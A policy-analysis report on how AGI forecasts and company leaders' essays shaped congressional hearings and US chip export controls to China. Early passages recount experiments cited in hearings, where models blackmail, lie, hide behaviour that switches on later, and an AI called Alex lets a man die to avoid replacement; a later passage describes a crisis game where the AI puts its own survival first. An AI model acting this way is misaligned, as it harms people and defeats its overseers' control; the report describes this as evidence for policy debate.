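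Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised the experiment himself and said it came from one of Clark's recent newsletters. The transcript has stronger evidence that Dunn read this newsletter than that any member read either of the two essays. Dunn stressed that it was only an experiment but worried that his own computer might one day use his banking data against him. Clark said he shouldn't worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that developers can hide such behavior in a model and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for it, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".

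Mowshowitz reasonably objected to Clark's answer. A company that publishes an alarming result has helped people understand the danger, but it has not explained why the danger is small.

Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, pressed Clark about a second test, in which an AI called Alex could let a man named Kyle die to avoid replacement. Clark first gave a general answer about edge cases, then agreed that Alex had sometimes chosen to save itself.

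Representative Scott Perry submitted a paper by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, to a U.S. House hearing. Representative Brad Sherman wants the government to study whether AI could develop ambitions of its own. In a summary of his AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, he cites research in *Nature* on models that deceive and even plot murder.

Lawmakers don't always mention the conditions of the experiments they cite. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "can lie", "can cheat" and "can even blackmail", according to the Congressional Record (2026), but he didn't say that researchers had set up the situation in which it did so. He attributed his wider fear that people could lose control of AI to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and to researchers he had met in California.

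In a hearing, an experiment has an advantage over a forecast because it shows something a model has already done. A lawmaker can find it alarming without believing that AGI will arrive by any particular year. But it is weaker evidence about the future than it sounds, since a model's behavior in a staged test doesn't establish how often it would do the same thing in ordinary use.

### Beall's two races

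Beall tried to separate two things that people in Washington usually call "the AI race". The first is a contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. He called this the ancient game of great power politics with new pieces, and he wanted the US to win it. The second is a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". If people lose control of such a system, having built it first won't help the US much.

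He recommended different policies for each race. For the first, he wanted tighter control of chips, less regulation and faster use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified program to test how easily people could lose control of a model or turn it into a weapon. He also said that if uncontrollable systems seemed close, the US should consider a narrow dialogue with China, provided each side could check what the other was doing.

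Beall was bolder in his written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, than in his spoken testimony. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, and said the US might need a treaty. When he testified, he left out the comparison and the word "treaty", joked that he was not proposing to send China a Facebook friend request, and promised advice that would "assure American victory". He may have judged that a committee devoted to competing with China would listen to him longer if he spoke this way.

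The distinction is useful, but the two races are hard to separate in practice because the same companies run in both, using the same chips and much of the same research. Deregulation that helps an American company sell more AI could also bring superintelligence sooner. Beall's partial answer was that speed relative to China matters more than absolute speed, so the US could slow China down and keep its lead without rushing. That helps only if the US uses its lead to develop AI more carefully.

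Several members understood the testimony to describe only one race. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that it had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis." Beall's warning was about the technology rather than about coming second. He had said that there could be a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one. Johnson then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the US down. Mahnken said "absolutely", while Clark compared safety features to seat belts and airbags, which help sell cars.

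Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project but didn't mention the US-China commission, which had done the same seven months earlier. When he asked Clark whether the comparison was sound, Clark said it was only partly right, because private companies had created advanced AI. But Clark thought the US should keep the necessary power and computing at home.

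Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, understood Beall's second race best. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced system, and whether any country's failure, including America's, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The US faces roughly this problem in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, because China's superintelligence is beyond human control. But Tokuda said Beall's testimony had made the threat clear, so she may never have seen the scenario. She had used most of her time on budget cuts and taxes, and had to ask for the answers in writing.

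Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, the step that matters most in both Aschenbrenner's forecast and *AI 2027*. He asked how the US could benefit while stopping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if that system occasionally tries blackmail. Moran then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran agreed about the red line, then repeated that the US had to win the race.

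### Ideas without their authors

Witnesses can bring an essay's ideas into a hearing without mentioning the essay. Clark, Amodei's co-founder, described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Beall later repeated it and credited "my friend Jack". Neither man named Amodei as its author, but the wording is distinctive enough to count as a citation of his essay.

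Clark also presented his company's forecast, saying in his opening statement that he believed powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He later told Darin LaHood that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, and told Moulton that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years". Members who quoted Clark could therefore cite a possible date, an expected date or a much looser range.

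Three months after Clark testified, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited the dates from Clark's testimony at the House Oversight Committee's September 17 hearing, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Someone who came across the forecast there would have been at least two steps away from anything Amodei wrote.

Hammond's other evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI models, which had found that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. GPT-5 could manage tasks that take human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings would bring agents to about nine hours, or a full working day, within 8 to 14 months. This forecast gave the subcommittee a short timeline that didn't depend on either essay, and by late 2026 agents often did finish day-long software tasks.

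Nancy Mace, who chaired the September hearing, mentioned Elon Musk's prediction that the singularity, the point at which AI builds its own successors, could come as early as 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and said he expected it sometime this decade. A few minutes later, John McGuire confused the two forecasts and attributed the 2026 date to Hammond.

At the June hearing, Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, said that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes nearly identical wording from a post about Zhipu that OpenAI had published that same week. Nunn or one of his staff had almost certainly read the post or notes based on it, but he didn't mention OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, and the post's title doesn't appear in the transcript.

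No passage in the June transcript matches "AI 2027" or "Situational Awareness" so closely, though members could have borrowed from either in the same way. Beall used the phrase "San Francisco consensus" for the view that very advanced AI may be near. The phrase recalls Aschenbrenner's claim that a few hundred people could see what was coming, but it fits the heads of the AI companies just as well.

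Moran's question is also hard to trace. He could have come across the idea of automated research in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, a summary of the scenario that highlights years of progress "happening in weeks", but the idea is about 60 years old. In the September hearing, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who called AI one of his favorite topics, went back to the original source. He read out the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and cause an "intelligence explosion".

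### One explicit citation

So far, only one person is known to have named either text in evidence to Congress. On April 16, 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, submitted *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) as written testimony to the same select committee. He praised "Situational Awareness" for predicting the central importance of security and identifying China as an adversary in AI. He called its author "a former OpenAI employee" and named Aschenbrenner only in a footnote.

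The count of one is based on the full transcripts of the June and September 2025 hearings, the written testimony of Beall and Mahmood, and five web searches for other hearings, speeches and bills from mid-2024 to late 2026. It is a minimum, because the research did not include a full-text search of the Congressional Record, and transcripts often omit written statements, where witnesses put their footnotes. Searching for "situational awareness" also produces false matches, because soldiers and journalists often use the phrase. Transformer praised lawmakers at the June hearing for their "situational awareness", which may have been a pun.

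Mahmood used the essay to argue that the government needs people who can see such threats coming. He also cited a 2022 study that charted the growth of computing and the 2020 research on scaling laws as examples of foresight. He wanted Congress to give $50 million to $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The office had received only $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Ten months earlier, Clark had asked the same committee to invest in the office.

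He also recommended minimum security standards for all large AI developers, which is close to what Aschenbrenner wanted. But he had plenty of newer evidence, including the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets. He cited Gladstone's "America's Superintelligence Project" for claims that foreign governments regularly steal AI models. Much of his testimony dealt with distillation, in which Chinese developers send an American model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic had counted over 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stricter employee vetting would do little to stop this, since the attackers use the product the company sells.

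Mahmood did not accept all of Aschenbrenner's essay either. He mentioned the commission's Manhattan Project proposal as an example of talk about nationalizing American AI, then wrote that American dominance "thrives under private competition". He thought China was more likely to nationalize AI. In his testimony, he wrote that Aschenbrenner had been right about espionage but did not mention Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project.

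A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI the same day. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether people in the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a participant, mentions neither essay, though a reporter could easily have left out a passing reference. It does say that many lawmakers worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, which fits Amodei's view that the models themselves had changed minds in Washington.

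Short timelines had reached Congress long before that. In September 2024 William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that companies could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, according to TechTarget. That matches the date of 2027 in Aschenbrenner's essay, which had come out three months earlier. But Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, according to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), and two people from the same company could easily reach the same date independently.

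### The bills

At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be in line with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He presented the bill right after the film clip and the story about the bunker. He said companies should release neither American nor Chinese AI until "we know it's safe" (as quoted in Transformer), but didn't explain how anyone would know. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody yet knows how to ensure that AGI has human values.

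Krishnamoorthi and the chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act that day. It would stop federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval, according to MeriTalk. The bill deals with Beall's first race and doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI.

Clark's forecast came up in a dispute over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering. Clark told Moulton that, with so little time left, states should keep the option to act if there was no federal law. Moulton hoped colleagues would remember this when they voted. Congress later rejected the moratorium, but the hearing probably had little to do with it. Transformer reports that Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were already asking their leader to remove the moratorium on the day of the hearing.

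Sanders opposed the idea of a race most strongly. In his February 2026 speech, he said the US should not compete with China to be first to build "an AI that destroys the planet", and he announced a bill to ban new AI data centers. In *Dem Rep. Casar*, a clip on the video site Grabien, Representative Greg Casar says that he and Sanders have also proposed a ban on superintelligence. Casar cites news of AI models escaping human control.

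The clearest link between either text and a bill is through *AI 2027* author Kokotajlo, who wrote that his team had advised Senator Cynthia Lummis's office on a draft, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), on June 12, 2025. It would protect some AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work. Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed it but objected that developers could keep their secrets by accepting liability, that they might black out too much, and that a 30-day deadline for disclosure could be too long in a crisis.

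This is Kokotajlo's own account, but he gave it in public, where Lummis's office could have contradicted him. He also listed the bill's faults, which he would have had less reason to do if he were inventing his influence. The scenario may have helped his team get the meeting, but once they were advising her staff directly, nobody in her office needed to have read it.

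## Company leaders' essays for chip export controls

Members of Congress mostly heard Amodei's ideas from his co-founder Jack Clark. But Amodei has also argued in print for keeping American AI chips out of China, which the Commerce Department can do without Congress. A rule on chip sales has a date and a list of products, so anyone can compare it with the proposals in an essay. Two decisions in early 2025 matched Amodei's requests, and the Trump administration undid both within months. In November 2026 it issued a rule much like one he had proposed almost two years earlier.

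### Altman's "democratic AI"

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about the subject first, in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He argued that either the US and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024).

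Altman wanted heavy investment in data centers and in training people to work on AI. He also suggested an international AI body, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites or the one that manages internet addresses. On chips, he asked for less than his language suggests. According to Axios (2024), which interviewed him the same day, he wanted the government to explain how it would apply export controls and to set rules for which chips, training data and code could go into data centers abroad. A company planning to build data centers abroad needs this information whether the rules are strict or loose.

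GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found Altman's requests more detailed than before, but also noted an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The argument for democracies leading in AI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, since a democracy could want to lead even if progress were slow.

A year later Altman doubted that export controls would solve the problem. According to Windows Central, he told CNBC in August 2025 that China could probably build capacity for running AI models faster than the US. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* contrasted him with Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls. Unlike Altman, Amodei has consistently campaigned for them.

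### Advice for a new president

Amodei published his first detailed case for chip export controls on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. He wrote it for the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They expected the first countries to build it to gain a strategic advantage.

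They tailored their argument to Trump, pointing out that the controls had begun in his first term and welcoming his promise to speed up data center construction. They wanted him to close a gap that let Chinese shell companies import American chips to data centers they were setting up in third countries. Under their proposal, data centers there would get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. The government would also track exported chips and keep the largest data centers in the US and its closest partner countries.

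Skeptics said that countries facing these conditions would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that the best Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were much weaker than Nvidia's, and that there was no notable cluster of them outside China. The head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expected the controls to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced manufacturing. This answer was good for 2025 but is less convincing over a decade, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia give Huawei money and a reason to improve.

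### The DeepSeek shock

Two weeks after the article, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Its app reached the top of Apple's App Store and, NBC DFW reported, roiled American markets. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underlying R1, had cost about $6 million. This low cost raised the possibility that AI no longer required so many chips and that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied that same week with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

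Amodei started with the link between spending and ability, using invented numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods and hardware also cut the cost of any given level of ability, to about a quarter each year by his guess, so the $100 million model would cost $25 million a year later. A company could keep the savings, or spend $100 million again on a model that would have cost $400 million the year before. On Amodei's numbers, that model would solve about 72 percent of the tasks. Because more intelligent systems are worth so much, he expects companies to choose the better model and raise their budgets too, which means that falling costs increase the demand for chips.

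Amodei used the same trend to argue that DeepSeek had done nothing extraordinary. A year of normal progress makes a model about four times cheaper to train. V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, which he generously counted as another factor of two, so a model eight times cheaper would have been on trend. Eight times V3's $6 million training cost is $48 million, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't check the comparison closely. The $6 million covered only the training of one model, and DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips, which he valued at about $1 billion.

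R1 impressed him less than V3 did. DeepSeek had made R1 by adding reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had with o1. The method was new enough that a company could get large gains for perhaps $1 million, so for a short time several companies could afford to compete. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the method.

He wrote that the AI he expected in 2026 or 2027 would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He didn't show how he arrived at millions, but the number is consistent with his other figures. DeepSeek's chips worked out at about $20,000 each, so two million would cost $40 billion. He expected several American companies to have millions of chips, but China couldn't make enough good ones itself and would have to buy or smuggle them. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to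 hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth.

Export controls would therefore decide between two outcomes. If China got millions of chips, both China and the US would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its AI to military uses. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might make that lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

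404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized the choice less favorably, as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Amodei said he wanted to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, not deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine. He also specifically asked for a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

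### Which steps need a short timeline

The argument's first step, that companies will put their savings into better models, holds whether AGI is two years away or twenty. But the claim that chip supply decides who has powerful AI depends on AGI arriving soon, because China is building its own chip industry and could train AGI on Chinese chips if AGI took until 2040. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that controls can hold autocracies back for a few years at most.

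Amodei's cost trend also limits how long the controls can work. Suppose powerful AI takes two million chips in 2027 and the number needed falls by three quarters each year, as the cost does. By 2029 it would take 125,000 chips, and less than a year later 50,000, the number DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. The real delay would be longer, since some of the savings come from newer chips that China couldn't buy. American companies would also have better models by then. But China would still have powerful AI, so a lead of a few years matters only if the US does something lasting with it.

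Amodei has proposed two uses for the lead. In 2025 he stressed that AI could help build better AI, which would widen the lead. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it a buffer that democracies could "spend" on developing AI more carefully. These uses compete, because slowing down to check a system leaves less time to get further ahead. He thought democracies could still move fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably, but he didn't say how much of the lead they should give up.

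Amodei writes in another footnote that he would oppose chip sales to China even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China will develop its own chips whatever the US does, so American sales only help it in the meantime. An official can therefore support his policy while rejecting his dates, much as some of Biden's advisers backed the October 2022 controls without being sure that AI would take off. For the same reason, a decision to tighten the controls doesn't show that anyone in government expects AGI by 2027.

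By late 2026 his two outcomes looked less distinct. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached the level of the leading American models that summer, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia product that the US bars China from buying. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that the training may have happened in data centers outside China. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek covered smuggling but not renting. A million chips may be hard to smuggle, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead. The Wall Street Journal article's warning about third countries had been more accurate.

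In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Amodei called smuggling "rampant" and put more weight on distillation, or copying American models' answers. He wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models, but not past them. He still held that China could not build more powerful models than the US without American chips.

His position is hard to refute because he can attribute any Chinese success to smuggled chips or copied answers. But there is evidence of both, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

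### Huang and Sacks on selling to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had opposed the controls for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He reasoned that developers tend to stay with the chips their programs run on, so Chinese companies that build on Nvidia keep paying an American supplier and depending on it. If they couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would learn to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei would earn the money to make better ones and sell them abroad.

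David Sacks, an investor Trump chose as his AI adviser, made a similar argument about the rest of the world. He thought the US would win by getting as many countries as possible to use its "stack" of chips, cloud services and models, and that Biden's last chip rule was driving friendly countries toward China. He defended sales of the H20, a chip well below Nvidia's best, as a way to compete with Huawei in China.

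Amodei scorned this in January 2026, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that AI chips are more like warheads than telephone equipment. He gave an argument for it that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that officials were relying on their experience with the internet and telecommunications. He expects AI to become the main source of military power, and thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II.

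The disagreement about chip exports is therefore largely about how powerful AI will become and how soon. Sacks is right to worry about market share if AI turns out to be a profitable but ordinary technology. But if a data center can soon do the work of millions of geniuses, the amount of computing power each country has in the next few years matters far more than who sells it. Huang's argument is stronger if AGI comes late, because by then Huawei would have had years of protected sales in China.

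When the US allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, China turned most deliveries away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. This is partial evidence for Amodei's view that China will not become "addicted" to American chips, and against Huang's position, because Nvidia can't keep a country dependent if its government refuses to be.

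But the refusals also pose a problem for Amodei's argument. A government that expected to fall permanently behind in 2027 for lack of chips would presumably take all it could get. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't expect powerful AI so soon, or thought their companies could get enough chips elsewhere. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, supports the second explanation. That August, China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. Each reportedly had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The policy therefore limited the chips' entry into the country more than Chinese companies' access to them. James also thought the sales came too late for Nvidia, because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market.

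Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter of 2026, and the investment bank Jefferies estimated that new limits on foreign data centers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away, have less computing power.

In the July 2026 statement, Amodei responded to critics who said that Anthropic wanted to ban Chinese open models to protect its business. He had never supported such a ban, and though he agreed that it would shield American companies from competition, he wrote that this "has never been my goal". The chip controls he does support also hold back his competitors, so his denial doesn't settle whether he has a commercial motive. His call for mandatory safety tests, which would apply to Anthropic's own models, counts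 somewhat in his favor.

### What the government decided

Biden's Commerce Department issued its last major chip rule on January 13, 2025, a week after Amodei and Pottinger's Wall Street Journal article. The rule let close allies buy AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and set security conditions for large data centers abroad. This was close to what Amodei and Pottinger wanted, but a rule that complicated takes months to write, so their article can't have produced it. They probably wanted to persuade Trump to keep a policy they knew was coming, but he withdrew it in May.

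| Date | Decision | Compared with Amodei's requests |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden limits AI chip sales worldwide, with security conditions for data centers | Close match |
| April 2025 | Trump administration halts H20 sales to China | Match |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the January rule | Opposite |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again | Opposite |
| November 2025 | It approves 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Hard to square with keeping the largest data centers among close partners |
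| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to China for 25 percent of the revenue | Opposite |
| By November 2026 | House passes a bill to control remote access to chips; other chip bills wait in the Senate | Match, but not law |
| November 2026 | New rule requires licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies | Close match |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China | The result he wanted, by the company's choice |
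| Early December 2026 | China still can't buy the most advanced chips; H200 sales stay legal but have stopped | Partial match |

The April 2025 halt is the most plausible effect of the DeepSeek essay, because Amodei had asked for exactly that less than three months earlier. But DeepSeek's success alone had alarmed Washington, and officials who read about its chips would have noticed the H20s without his help. The administration lifted the halt three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal came after Huang visited the White House, according to Windows Central.

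When the White House published its AI strategy that same month, Anthropic praised much of it but said strict export controls were still a crucial next step. The essay may have contributed to the ban in April, but it did not keep the ban in place.

Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported the same testimony.

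Nvidia's reported sales then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's figures, that would be about 120,000 chips. This is more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025, but far fewer than the millions Amodei thought China would need.

The policy changed again in November. Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Days later the government filed its rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote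 Access* (2026), data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips. So do most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion. On November 17 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s to China, although the government had not withdrawn its permission.

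This rule comes closer than any other Trump decision to what Amodei and Pottinger had proposed, but it has several more obvious causes. The Megaspeed affair had just shown how chips could reach Chinese users through Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. Tang reports that the House had already passed a similar bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, who argued that controls on physical shipments let China use American technology "through the cloud". The idea was common by late 2026, and officials didn't need to have read their January 2025 newspaper article to think of it.

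The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the bureau normally writes its own. Perhaps the White House didn't trust Kessler's office to do it. The bureau also referred to "super intelligence" chips, but by then that was just the administration's term for AI chips.

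In June 2026 Amodei endorsed two bills: OVERWATCH, which would give Congress a say over chip sales, and MATCH, which is meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. Proposals before the Senate in November would have let lawmakers review licenses for chip sales to China and required the Commerce Department to track AI chips, another of Amodei and Pottinger's requests.

Amodei does not think he has been persuasive. In January 2026, a month after the H200 decision, he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and careful regulation. He blamed the money to be made from AI, which he estimated at trillions of dollars a year.

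### Access to officials

Company leaders can reach the government without essays. Huang argued his case directly to Trump, and Technopolis News says the two brokered the H200 arrangement together. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 Altman talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development in an emergency, and previewed OpenAI's next models in other meetings.

Anthropic works with the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, as Crouse noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (2025). Its staff testify before Congress and submit advice on White House plans. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals on model testing and job losses. He has spoken at the Council on Foreign Relations, whose members include many former officials (*CEO Speaker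 Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). An official who repeats his argument about chips could have heard it through any of these channels.

Anthropic's relations with the White House were often bad. Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. Amodei responded in October 2025 with a statement on American leadership in AI, writing that Anthropic shared the administration's goals and would say so when it disagreed about the means. Sacks knew what Amodei wanted but was not persuaded, and the next summer he compared Amodei's plan for testing models to the motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

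Some of the people who designed the original controls now help Anthropic make its case for export controls. Tarun Chhabra, one of them, testified for the company before a Senate committee on December 2, 2025. He most wanted senators to remember his point about access to advanced chips (Chhabra, 2025). He also told them that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep America's lead.

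In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thanks Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, for comments on a draft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thanks Jason Matheny, another former Biden official. These acknowledgments are solid evidence that two former officials read his drafts, so passages that resemble government policy may have come from the people who wrote it.

Serving officials and lawmakers have taken up some of Amodei's ideas, though not always from his essays. Jill Tokuda, for instance, cited his idea of a tax on AI revenue at the June 2025 hearing. Amodei, in turn, quoted Vance's 2025 Paris speech in his July 2026 statement. In that speech, the vice president warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries.

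## Staff and career officials: briefings, exercises and a 2026 survey

Vance and Sullivan told interviewers that they had read "AI 2027", but congressional aides and career officials seldom give interviews. Few of them have time for a 165-page essay. They are more likely to encounter arguments from these texts in a summary, a briefing, a course or a crisis game, often without learning the text's title. Such influence leaves little evidence. Two exceptions are a 2025 forum in the Capitol, whose organizers published the background reading, and a 2026 survey of people who work on national security.

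### Summaries, demonstrations and fellowships

On April 3, 2025, the day "AI 2027" came out, the Center for AI Policy published a summary and urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the group, which may explain why the summary appeared so quickly. An aide who read only the summary would have learned about the scenario from an advocacy group that wanted Congress to act on it.

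The group also demonstrated AI's dangers to congressional staff. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes an event in a House office building with researchers from 14 universities. Staff and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. Such a demonstration can alarm people who have never seen a forecast of AGI.

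Universities also teach staff. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI held a three-day course in August 2026, the *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Policy fellowships pay specialists to work in a congressional office or an agency, usually for a year or two. A fellow who has read Aschenbrenner can put his argument into a memo without naming him. But there is no public list of what fellows have read, so any estimate of their effect is guesswork.

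### Games about AGI

The "AI 2027" team has turned its scenario into a game. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing it for an afternoon at a conference table with about a dozen players and a facilitator from the team. One person played the US president, another his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable with each round.

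In the game, AI improves at the pace that "AI 2027" forecasts. The players practice responding to superhuman AI in 2027 without having to decide whether it is likely. An official could leave worried about how a president would handle such a crisis and still find the date absurd, or come to accept the date without examining the case for it. Adler's title suggests that the game changed his mind about something, but he was already an AI researcher. It is unclear how many officials have played.

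Officials can also influence the authors. The AI Futures Project says "AI 2040" draws on tabletop exercises and on discussions with policymakers and national security experts, so an official who agrees with the sequel may have helped shape it.

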